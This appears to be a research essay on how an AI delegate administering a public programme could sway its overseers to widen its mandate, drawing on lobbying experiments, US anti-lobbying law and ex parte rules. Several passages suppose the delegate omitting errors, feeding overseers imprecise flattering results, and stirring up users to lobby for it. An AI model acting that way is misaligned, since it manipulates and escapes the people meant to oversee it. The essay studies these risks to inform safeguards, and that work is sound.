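*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in the lower house of an unnamed southern US state. A staffer from the legislature's Veterans Caucus gave members private briefings on bills to help military veterans. (The staffer was Zelizer himself, judging by his account in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.) Each of the 76 members in the experiment was briefed on four of 16 bills, chosen at random. For each bill, the staffer handed over a one-page report and explained the problem it addressed, its cost and how it would change the law. He avoided saying what other politicians or interest groups thought.

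The main outcome was cosponsorship, or publicly signing on as a bill's supporter. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between members and between bills, Zelizer estimated the effect at 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. (An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.) This is a large increase relative to the starting rate, but it amounts to about one extra cosponsorship for every 20 bills explained. The effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which members would have known about anyway, so the briefings probably did more than draw attention to the bills.

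The briefings worked mainly on members who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured that inclination by how often a member had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. When the member and sponsor had little in common, a briefing made almost no difference. At an average level of similarity, it raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%. Hall and Miler found the same pattern in lobbyists' contacts with a House committee.

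One bill contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected after the briefings but before the vote. Members who had been briefed on the bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than members who had not. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill that he picked out afterwards. Still, the result suggests that members listened to the content, and that an honest briefing can lower support as well as raise it. A delegate that wrote the briefings about its own mandate could omit any mention of such an error.

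The setting also favoured the staffer. The legislators were part-time and had few staff, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans some years earlier, and the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills then fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Members therefore had few other sources of information on the subject, and the overseers of an AI-run programme might be in the same position.

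A briefing can also affect people who never receive it. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer argues that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow, because legislators take cues from colleagues they work with. Two earlier randomized studies found no substantial cue-taking, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If Zelizer is right, counting only the legislators a delegate addresses would understate the delegate's influence.

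### Lobbyists with the same information

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested the same idea with lobbyists and found no effect. Working with three lobbyists, they ran one experiment in the same southern legislature and three in a northern one that pays high salaries and meets year-round. In the southern experiment, they counted cosponsorships. The northern experiments concerned funding for higher education, so they counted tweets of support, because members can't cosponsor a line in a budget.

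| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Legislators | Support without the lobbyist's information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| North, May 2016 | College's own lobbyist, email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| North, January 2017 | Same lobbyist, email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| North, March 2018 | Trade association president, email | 196 | 0% | 0% |

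None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The northern results are also less informative than they look, because so few legislators tweeted. To test whether repeated lobbying had an effect, Camp and colleagues compared members who received the information in both 2016 and 2017 with members who received it in neither year. There was one expression of support in one group and two in the other.

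The southern experiment is the better test. An advocate, a disabled veteran who was well connected in the legislature, gave information to some members, and the caucus staffer gave the same information to others. Members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer had explained, compared with 16.3% in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators accept information from nonpartisan staff but are wary of it from lobbyists.

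Their own adjusted figures support this less firmly. By chance, the staffer had drawn more than his share of two popular bills. Adjusting for that shrank his estimated effect to 4.0 points (standard error 3.1), so it could be zero. The advocate's was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1), and the gap of about five points between them could also be due to chance. The staffer's earlier success makes a real effect of four or five points plausible, but nobody has yet shown that legislators would have responded differently to the same words from a lobbyist.

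If legislators trust their staff more than lobbyists, that would matter a great deal for reverse capture. A delegate that asks for wider powers has a stake in the decision, as a lobbyist does. But a legislator who consults it every day for routine facts may come to think of it as staff.

Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists arrived when the bills were largely written, and that lobbying may have more effect while bills are being drafted. They also cite two earlier field experiments on different ways of lobbying. In one, by Grose and colleagues, lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol. In the other, by Yan, a phone call from an interest group had no effect, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

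### How officials weigh evidence

A legislator may cosponsor a bill to please a colleague, so cosponsorship is an indirect measure of belief. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs by asking 764 municipal officials in Brazil, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showing them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved roughly a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though probably less than they should have. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

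In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research into tax reminder letters. The letters, which tell people when their taxes are due, are cheap, and several studies had found that they work. Between 15 and 24 months later, 31.7% of the towns in the control group used them. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, a result of borderline statistical significance. Beliefs had also shifted among the towns' tax officials, few of whom can have attended.

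This is the best evidence that an argument can change what a government does more than a year later, whereas most of AI's effect on the British participants' opinions had faded within months. A policy, like a widened mandate, can stay in place after the enthusiasm for it fades. However, only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised adoption by only about four percentage points. The policy was also easy to like, because reminder letters cost little, offend few people and bring in money. A request to relax the limits on an AI system would probably meet more resistance.

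Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared officials with experts. Their 400 respondents came from workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw new results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and then revised their probabilities.

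Respondents changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville estimate that these two habits could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger, and give a range of likely values 31% narrower, than someone who started with the same beliefs and updated them correctly. If that person expected a gain of 5 points and gave a likely range 10 points wide, the typical respondent would expect a gain of nearly 5.5 points and give a range about 7 points wide.

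Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news. But in their experiment, whether a result counted as good news depended on what the official already believed. Vivalt and Coville ran a cleaner test by assigning good or bad news at random, though their data were hypothetical and their respondents faced no penalty for being too hopeful.

Policymakers started out more confident than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. Yet Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups handled new evidence, so neither expertise nor holding office visibly protected people from giving too much weight to good news and too little to precision. A delegate could benefit from both habits by reporting a stream of promising but imprecise results about itself, without saying anything false. People took more account of precision when they saw the sample size than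 when they saw an equivalent confidence interval, so one remedy is for overseers to require a sample size with every result.

### What a better lawyer is worth

Judges are harder to study, because courts don't let researchers send judges arguments at random. But some courts assign defence lawyers at random. In Philadelphia, one murder defendant in five was assigned to the public defender's office, and the others got court-appointed private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that, compared with the appointed lawyers, the public defenders cut the rate of murder convictions by 19% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

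The difference in outcomes between appointed lawyers and public defenders shows how much the lawyer matters, but not that eloquence sways judges and juries. The appointed lawyers earned little per case and often prepared less, while the public defenders worked in teams with investigators. Some of the difference also arose in plea bargains, which lawyers negotiate with prosecutors. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) comes closer to measuring individual skill by comparing lawyers within one public defender's office in Las Vegas. Clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience served 17% less time on average than clients of a lawyer in their first year.

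A small group of specialists does much of the arguing at the US Supreme Court. Reuters' *The Echo Chamber* (2014) examined the lawyers who asked the Court to hear an appeal between 2004 and 2012, and found that 66 of them, under 1%, took part in 43% of the cases it chose to decide. The Court was at least six times as likely to hear their appeals as those of other private lawyers. Such lawyers can choose promising cases and wealthy clients, so their skill can't explain all of this.

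In *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006) measured the quality of oral arguments using the grades Justice Harry Blackmun privately gave the lawyers who appeared before him. Justices were more likely to vote for the side with the better grade, even after the researchers controlled for each justice's ideology and other features of the case. A strong case makes its lawyer look good, which may explain part of the result. Still, the quality of advocacy seems to have made some difference even to experienced judges who read written briefs from both sides.

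All of these lawyers were within the ordinary human range of skill, and they usually faced a trained opponent. The Philadelphia result may be the most relevant to a delegate that wanted a generous reading of its mandate, because thorough preparation seems to help a lot in court and an AI system could prepare every case thoroughly.

### Letters from the public

Officials also respond to what they think the public wants, and they may be wrong about it. Yan's experiment suggests that constituents can succeed where an interest group fails. But Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn what their constituents thought, and he argues that they misjudge public opinion as a result. Indifference to polls might protect a legislator from manufactured opinion, but it might also leave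 her to judge opinion only by the messages she receives.

Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, tested whether legislators could tell AI-written emails from those written by people. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 emails about six policy issues to about 7,000 state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model that wrote far worse than today's models, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI's emails less often, but by less than two percentage points. Offices that could spot AI-written emails would presumably have ignored many more of them. Staff write many of the replies, and a reply doesn't mean a legislator has changed position, so the experiment shows only that such emails could pass as constituents' mail.

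### The gas heater vote in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The rules would have required manufacturers to meet rising targets for electric models and pay a fee on each gas appliance. The agency had worked on them for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

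Before the vote, the agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, republished from the Los Angeles Times, reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

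Agency staff became suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

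Three denials out of five are alarming, but five answers are too few to estimate how many of the other 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the true share of false messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the sample wasn't random, since 97% of the people contacted never answered.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though the company offers it to clients. He says the emails came from outreach to more than half a million people. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency did not conclude that AI had generated the comments.

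Whether the emails decided the vote is harder still. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But he had a service to promote, and the board was under plenty of other pressure:

- Almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count. Takemura reports that the gas utility and its allies had urged local officials to object and had spread misleading information.
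- The US Attorney in the region had warned that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down a ban on gas in new buildings in Berkeley.
- About 250 people took part in the meeting itself, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new equipment and the strain on the power grid.

Any of these could have persuaded a wavering member, and some members may have opposed the rules from the start. The margin was two votes, so a small influence could have mattered, but the record doesn't show which one did, or whether the result would have been different without the emails.

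This was ordinary industry lobbying, not reverse capture, but it matters here because the agency could not establish who had written to it, even with a cybersecurity team and months to investigate. Similarly, two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told a newspaper that they had never sent the comments on air rules submitted under their names.

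The South Coast agency is considering a system to check that each comment comes from a human, and a bill introduced in California in February 2026 would let public bodies ignore AI-generated comments. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the heater rules, worries that false comments will make officials distrust genuine ones, and that strict checks will discourage people from commenting. Either outcome would help a delegate whose critics were mostly members of the public, since it wouldn't need to persuade them if its overseers no longer believed their comments or received fewer of them.

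### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Genuine public protest can also put pressure on those who control an AI system. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that many people used in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested. Some missed a tool they had built their work around, while others wrote about the old model as a friend or companion they had lost. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the next month, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The remaining users campaigned again, with petitions and public appeals, but OpenAI went ahead.

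Unlike a legislature, OpenAI has customers to keep, and it may have brought the model back simply because subscribers were cancelling. There is also no sign that GPT-4o tried to cause the protest. But OpenAI, like an overseer, had the power to withdraw the system, and people's attachment to it helped delay the withdrawal by about six months. An AI delegate that talked every day with the people who depended on its programme could gain defenders in the same way, whether or not it tried to. Checking that each letter came from a real person would not help its overseers, because the defenders would be real people who meant what they wrote.

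## Rules that forbid a delegate to lobby those who set its mandate

An agency that wants a wider mandate can ask the public to press the legislature for it. The US Congress has tried to stop federal agencies from doing this since 1908. Its rules limit how agencies spend public money on publicity, but officials can still lobby members of Congress directly.

### The Forest Service and its press office

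Congress wrote the earliest of these rules in response to publicity by the Forest Service, which Gifford Pinchot headed until 1910. Carpenter treats the agency as a leading example of bureaucratic autonomy. Pinchot's press office supplied newspapers with material about forestry and kept large mailing lists of people who might spread its message. Many western members of Congress disliked the agency's control over grazing and logging in their states and objected to its using public money to win support for its policies.

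In 1908 Congress barred the Service from paying to prepare or publish newspaper and magazine articles. But the ban expressly allowed it to give facts to all writers on equal terms, so the press office could go on issuing news. In 1913, after another office in the Agriculture Department had advertised for a publicity expert, Congress forbade every agency to pay such experts unless Congress had specifically set aside money for them. Agencies could get around that rule by changing the job's title.

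### The Anti-Lobbying Act

In 1919 Representative James Good told the House that a colleague had found thousands of telegrams on his desk asking for appropriations, and that some official in Washington had prompted them by wiring people around the country. Good thought the telegrams had cost the government more than $7,500, and he introduced a ban on the practice. The Department of Justice's *Constraints Imposed by 18 U.S.C. § 1913 on Lobbying Efforts* (1989) reproduces the law, now known as the Anti-Lobbying Act.

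The Act forbids anyone to use money appropriated by Congress, directly or indirectly, to pay for a personal service, advertisement, telegram, telephone call, letter, printed matter "or other device" that is "intended or designed" to influence a member of Congress for or against legislation or an appropriation. The ban applies whether or not anyone has introduced a bill. Congress can allow such spending, but only expressly.

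The Act also makes an exception for communication with Congress through official channels. Officials may reply to a member who asks for their views, and may request laws or money they think they need to do public business efficiently. An official who broke the original law could face a fine of up to $500 and a year in prison, and would lose his job.

Congress rewrote the Act in 2002 to cover attempts to influence officials of any government, including state and local ones, on policies and ratifications as well as legislation. The Act apparently applies to anyone who spends federal appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Congress with Appropriated Funds* (2015), so it could cover a company that ran an AI system under a federal contract. But Congress also replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones. And it exempted any communication if the Attorney General,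 who serves in the branch of government that the Act is meant to restrain, thinks that prohibiting it might violate the Constitution or interfere with foreign policy or national security.

### How the executive branch reads the Act

The department had been narrowing the Act long before 2002. In 1961 the Peace Corps wanted Congress to establish it by statute, and its director, Sargent Shriver, and an employee, Bill Moyers, visited members to ask for their support. After a congressman complained, the Department of Justice's *Lobbying by Executive Branch Personnel* (1961) concluded that the visits were legal, although a literal reading of the Act would have forbidden them. It added that a department could help members draft bills, even unasked. A delegate could therefore lobby for the law that defined its own mandate and offer to help draft it.

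William Barr's 1989 opinion for the Attorney General went further. It allowed officials to lobby members of Congress directly, and to give speeches and publish articles calling on the public to do the same. They could also promote the administration's position in private messages, as long as they did not spend significant public money asking people to press Congress. Barr concluded that the Act prohibits only large publicity campaigns of the kind Good had complained about. He noted that $7,500 in 1919 was worth roughly $50,000 in 1989.

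Barr defended this reading partly on constitutional grounds. The Constitution requires the president to recommend measures to Congress and to see that the laws are carried out, and Barr argued that a president can't do either without talking freely to legislators and the public. He also relied on the usual rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. Less convincingly, he argued that Congress had given the "express authorization" the Act requires by continuing to fund jobs whose holders traditionally promoted the president's programme.

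By then the Act had been in force for seventy years without a prosecution. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2015 that there had apparently still been no prosecution or indictment. Since the 2002 amendment, a breach has carried no criminal penalty.

The department has read the Act more strictly for people who do not act on the president's behalf. According to the Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 1913 to “Grass Roots” Lobbying* (2005), federal employees who represent their unions during paid working hours may lobby Congress directly, because another law allows it, but may not ask the public to do so. The opinion found no reason to read the Act narrowly for these employees, because union representatives don't share the president's constitutional role.

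### The yearly riders and the EPA's water rule

Congress also attaches conditions, called riders, to its annual spending laws. They date from 1951, when a congressman from Wisconsin complained about how many public relations staff the government employed and how much they published. One rider bars agencies from using federal money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorized. Another bars them from using it for material meant to support or defeat a bill before Congress, unless they present the material to Congress itself. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) confirms that the propaganda rider still applies in fiscal year 2026.

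The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, interprets the riders. It treats three kinds of publicity as propaganda: purely partisan material, material that glorifies the agency, and covert material, which hides the agency's part in producing it. It identifies grassroots lobbying by looking for a clear appeal to the public to contact members of Congress about a pending bill.

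GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) applies both tests to a dispute about how far an agency's own authority reaches. In 2014 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a rule defining which waters the Clean Water Act protects, while opponents in Congress introduced bills to block it. The EPA promoted the rule through Thunderclap, a service that posted one message on many people's social media accounts at once. The message, which read in part, "I support EPA's efforts to protect it for my health", appeared on 980 accounts in September 2014 and may have reached about 1.8 million people.

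GAO found that the message was covert propaganda because the supporters' friends and followers did not know the EPA had written it and would have taken it for the supporters' own words. The EPA had identified itself only to the 980 supporters, on the page where they signed up.

The lobbying finding concerned two links in an EPA blog post of April 2015. The words "sick from pollution" linked to an article by the Surfrider Foundation, and "alliance of brewers" linked to a page of the Natural Resources Defense Council. Both environmental groups' pages had buttons leading to forms for writing to Congress in defence of clean water protections. GAO held that the EPA had associated itself with these appeals by choosing to link to them. Because the agency had spent money on purposes Congress had ruled out, GAO also concluded that it had violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend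 money they have not been given. An official who knowingly breaks that law can be fined up to $5,000 and imprisoned for up to two years.

In its formal reply, the EPA (2016) rejected both findings. It argued that Thunderclap's users were more than conduits, because each had chosen to take part and could have rewritten the message. GAO had cleared the Defense Department for giving talking points to retired officers who appeared as television analysts, and the EPA considered its own case the same. It also pointed out that a reader of the blog post needed a second click to reach the brewers' appeal to Congress. Neither the EPA nor GAO had found evidence that the surfers' page contained such an appeal on the day the blog post went up. The EPA said it had disciplined nobody and did not need to take further steps.

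GAO has the better argument about Thunderclap, because the agency wrote a first-person testimonial to itself for other people to post. GAO's finding about the links is weaker, because it first visited the surfers' page in June, two months after the blog post, and an agency can't reasonably be held responsible for every later change to someone else's website.

Other decisions show how much depends on the form of a message:

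| Communication | GAO's finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration editorials for newspapers | Violation | Editors knew the source, but readers did not |
| EPA tweets about "myths" for the public to share | No violation | Each tweet carried the agency's account name |
| Transportation Department displays about airbags | No violation | GAO saw an obvious lobbying ploy, but no appeal to contact Congress |
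| Health department web page for signing a letter on health reform | No violation | The letter was addressed to the president |
| Agriculture secretary's remarks on fire funding | Violation | The secretary urged listeners to contact Congress |

In the last of these decisions, GAO found against the Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service. The decision conflicts with the spirit of Barr's opinion. Barr thought officials could publicly ask citizens to lobby Congress without breaking the Anti-Lobbying Act, but GAO held that similar remarks, and a press release that quoted them, broke the riders. The Department of Justice, however, maintains that GAO's interpretations do not bind the executive branch.

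### Complaints since 2025

Around the government shutdown of autumn 2025, at least 10 of the 15 cabinet departments posted messages blaming Democrats or the "radical left", as Castanet's *The blame game is on at federal agencies* reports. Several agencies also emailed their employees in support of a funding bill then before the Senate, according to MS NOW's *Trump administration's official shutdown guidance*. Common Cause (2025), an advocacy group, complained that the White House had violated the Anti-Lobbying Act.

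These messages were unusually partisan, but they may have complied with the lobbying rules. In the reported texts, the agencies told readers whom to blame but did not ask them to contact Congress, so GAO would probably not find the clear appeal that its test requires for a violation. GAO's test for partisan material is also lenient, because an agency can usually defend a message with some connection to its official work.

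A different watchdog considered the shutdown messages under the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees. It warned the agencies about "derogatory" messages but decided not to discipline them (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*). In February 2026, a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2026) raised with GAO the White House's lobbying for the SAVE Act, an election bill. GAO does not appear to have published a decision on the letter or the shutdown messages.

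GAO also depends on agencies for its facts. When it investigated the water rule, the EPA couldn't say what its social media work had cost, because it did not track staff time by project. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* describes more serious gaps in an 18-month audit that ended in September 2026. Two agencies did not respond to GAO's requests for information about access to their computer systems, and others withheld part of what it asked for. GAO can sue for records, but a House subcommittee approved a bill in April 2026 that would limit this power and cut GAO's budget by $200 million, according to POGO's *Weakening GAO harms taxpayers and decreases accountability*.

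### An English rule for councils

England has a similar rule for local councils, whose powers come from Parliament. A 2011 government code tells them not to pay lobbyists to influence members of Parliament, ministers or officials, and not to pay for stands at party conferences to win politicians over. Councils only have to take the code into account, but since 2014 a minister has been able to order them to comply. The overseer therefore enforces the rule, unlike in the American system, and a minister might use this power to quieten a council with a justified complaint. As in the United States, council leaders can still make their case to members of Parliament themselves.

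### How the rules would work on an AI delegate

All these rules depend heavily on spending, which would be a poor measure of an AI system's influence. Suppose a system running a benefits programme already talked with 100,000 claimants a month. It could add a sentence to each conversation asking them to write to their representative, at almost no extra cost. Under Barr's reading, this might never count as a significant expenditure. GAO's approach would work better, because it recognises no minimum amount when enforcing similar restrictions. According to Protect Democracy, even a single dollar or a retweet is enough to violate them.

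GAO's test also has a gap, because it requires an appeal. The system could convince claimants that a limit on its powers was delaying their payments and leave them to decide what to do. Many would complain to their representatives without being asked, much as ChatGPT users complained when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The ban on covert propaganda would at least require the system to identify itself, but telling people that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive.

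It would also be hard to decide whether an AI system's messages were "intended or designed" to influence Congress. Its operators might not have intended this, and the system might have learned to send such messages through training that rewarded it for satisfying claimants. The penalties would fall on people or companies, so someone would have to be answerable for what the system said.

The largest gap in the American rules is that they place almost no limit on what a persuasive delegate may say to legislators in private. Congress left this gap deliberately. In 1950 the chairman of a House committee on lobbying said that agencies needed to be able to give Congress their views, request laws and draft bills. Legislators depend on officials for knowledge, and honest advice can also count against a proposal, as it seems to have done for the badly drafted bill in Zelizer's experiment. A complete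 ban on contact would deprive legislators of such warnings. Courts and agencies do ban private contact in some pending cases, but legislatures generally have no equivalent rule.

Congress might be able to regulate an AI delegate more strictly than it regulates officials. Barr's constitutional arguments rest on the president's duties and his election by the whole country, and the 2005 opinion declined to extend them to union representatives. A president could reply that the system was speaking for him, as his appointees do, but that reply would be weaker if the system argued for its own powers without his instructions.

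### What AI developers tell their models

AI developers have begun to write rules about how their models may influence people, and these rules address the manner of persuasion more directly than the lobbying laws do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to influence the people they answer to only by legitimate means, and not to deceive or manipulate them. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

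The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec come closer to a ban on lobbying. They forbid a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others. They also forbid it to pursue self-preservation or gather resources as an end in itself. A delegate that followed these rules would not campaign for a wider mandate, though it could presumably still explain the case for one if its overseers asked.

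Rules against manipulation would probably leave much of AI's persuasive advantage in place, because that advantage seems to come mainly from making more factual claims. Under Anthropic's rules, this would be legitimate persuasion if the claims were true and relevant. Rules against manipulation also depend on training that may not fully work, and each company interprets and tests its own rules, much as the Justice Department interprets the Anti-Lobbying Act.

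Companies also publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for, and these frameworks differ on persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework but dropped it as a tracked category in April 2025, preferring to deal with it through the Model Spec and restrictions on political use. Anthropic's framework set no threshold for persuasion in its 2025 versions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

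The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closest to addressing reverse capture. Companies that sign it agree to assess their most advanced models for four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes that risk as covering attempts to target high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so an assessment could test whether a model can manipulate an audience like a legislative committee.

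## Keeping interested parties away from the decider

American law places few limits on what an agency may tell legislators in private, but in certain kinds of cases it bans *ex parte contact*, which is contact between the deciding official and one side without the other side present or informed. Courts go further with a few juries and isolate them from almost everyone. Both methods keep persuasive messages from reaching the decider, so the decider doesn't have to resist them. They are harder to use on a delegate that supplies most of what its overseers know.

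### The ban in formal proceedings

The Administrative Procedure Act governs how federal agencies make decisions. Its strictest rules apply to formal proceedings, in which an agency must hold a hearing and decide on the record, much as a court would. The Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act* gives the text of section 557(d), which Congress added in 1976. That section bars interested persons outside the agency from communicating privately about the merits of a case with anyone likely to take part in deciding it, or from knowingly getting somebody else to do so. The deciders may not start such communications with interested persons either.

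The ban begins no later than when the agency gives notice of a hearing. Anyone who learns earlier that a hearing is coming is bound from that moment. If a forbidden contact happens, the official involved must put any letters, a memo of anything said aloud, and the replies on the public record. The agency can then require a party that knowingly broke the rule to show why it should not lose its case for breaking it.

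Section 554(d) of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* separates the roles of people who work for the same agency. The employee who presides over a hearing may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not advise on the decision in "that or a factually related case", except openly as a witness or lawyer. The section exempts agency heads and applications for initial licences. An initial licence is probably the closest thing in these rules to a delegate's first mandate, so the separation would not apply to the decision where overseers might want it most.

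### A dinner during the air traffic controllers' case

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, applied the ban in *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1982). In August 1981 the controllers' union, PATCO, called an illegal strike, and the three members of the labour authority had to decide whether to revoke its right to represent the controllers. On 21 September one of them, Leon Applewhaite, had dinner with Albert Shanker, a friend who led a large teachers' union. Shanker had arranged the dinner to tell him that PATCO did not deserve so severe a punishment. They talked mostly about other things, but spent the last 10 or 15 minutes on strikes by public employees, and Shanker compared revocation to "killing a union".

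Applewhaite had favoured revocation at a meeting on the afternoon of the dinner. For more than two weeks afterwards he looked for a milder penalty that the authority's chairman might also accept, and he returned to revocation only on 9 October. Meanwhile a colleague's lawyer told the FBI about the dinner. The court learned of the investigation a day before it was to hear the union's appeal and ordered a special hearing. The judge who conducted it found that the dinner had at most a temporary effect on Applewhaite.

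The court held that the ban covered Shanker, although he was not a party to the case, because his interest in it was greater than the general public's. It called his behaviour unacceptable and thought Applewhaite should have ended the conversation, but it let the decision stand. An improper contact makes a decision voidable, which means a court may set it aside but doesn't have to. Judges consider how serious the contact was, whether it influenced the result, whether the side that made it benefited, whether opponents could reply, and whether a new proceeding would achieve anything. Shanker had made no threats or promises, his side had lost, and PATCO had already made the same arguments openly.

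The court was more lenient about two other contacts. The transportation secretary had telephoned two members to ask for a quick decision. Officials may answer questions about the progress of a case, but the court would have preferred the members to record the calls, because a procedural question can be a subtle attempt to influence the outcome. The court did not object to a budget meeting between Applewhaite and the official prosecuting the union, though it thought they might have postponed their short discussion there of a relevant legal memo.

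### Rules made without a hearing

Agencies make most of their rules informally, by publishing a proposal, collecting comments and issuing a final version. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't ban private contact in these proceedings, and judges have disagreed about whether courts should. In the 1950s, a man who wanted a television channel took each member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to lunch and gave them each a turkey two years in a row. The D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's decision.

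The D.C. Circuit's *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) went much further. The FCC had proposed limits on what cable and subscription television could show. After the public comment period, it met many interested parties and tried to negotiate a result they could all accept. The court ruled against this. According to *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (Nathanson, 1977), the gist of the opinion was that once an agency has proposed a rule, its officials and interested persons should not discuss the merits outside public meetings or hearings.

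Four years later, in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the same court was much more tolerant. The case concerned the EPA's limits on pollution from coal-burning power plants. After the comment period, the agency had met interest groups, Senator Robert Byrd of coal-producing West Virginia, and the president, according to the Cato Institute's *regulatory oversight wins court*. In the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1981), the court required the EPA to put summaries of important conversations in the public file but excused it from recording a meeting with White House officials. The court reasoned that requiring every rule to have factual support in the record was enough to stop private pressure from subverting the process. It also found that the challengers had failed to show that Byrd persuaded the agency to rely on anything improper.

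The court's reasoning works only if the persuader did not supply the record. If an AI delegate provided most of the facts in the record, a rule that suited the delegate would have plenty of factual support.

Some agencies have settled on a compromise. In response to criticism from judges, the EPA told its staff to follow a "middle course" once it had proposed a rule. They should avoid private conversations about the merits where they could, and when they couldn't, write a detailed memo of the conversation and file it with the public comments.

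The FCC (1997) revised its rules on such contacts. In a *permit-but-disclose* proceeding, the usual kind for making rules, a company may meet commissioners in private but must then file a public memo that names those present and summarises what it argued. The memo is normally due within two business days. Most contact must stop about a week before the commissioners vote. These rules let commissioners keep receiving information and give opponents a chance to answer, but they rely on the persuader's own account of what it said.

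### Why exclusion works better than correction

When jurors hear something they should not have heard, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, which found that the evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after such instructions. People resist being told what not to consider, and judges often phrase the instructions obscurely. Jurors also build the evidence into a story, which makes it hard to take one piece out.

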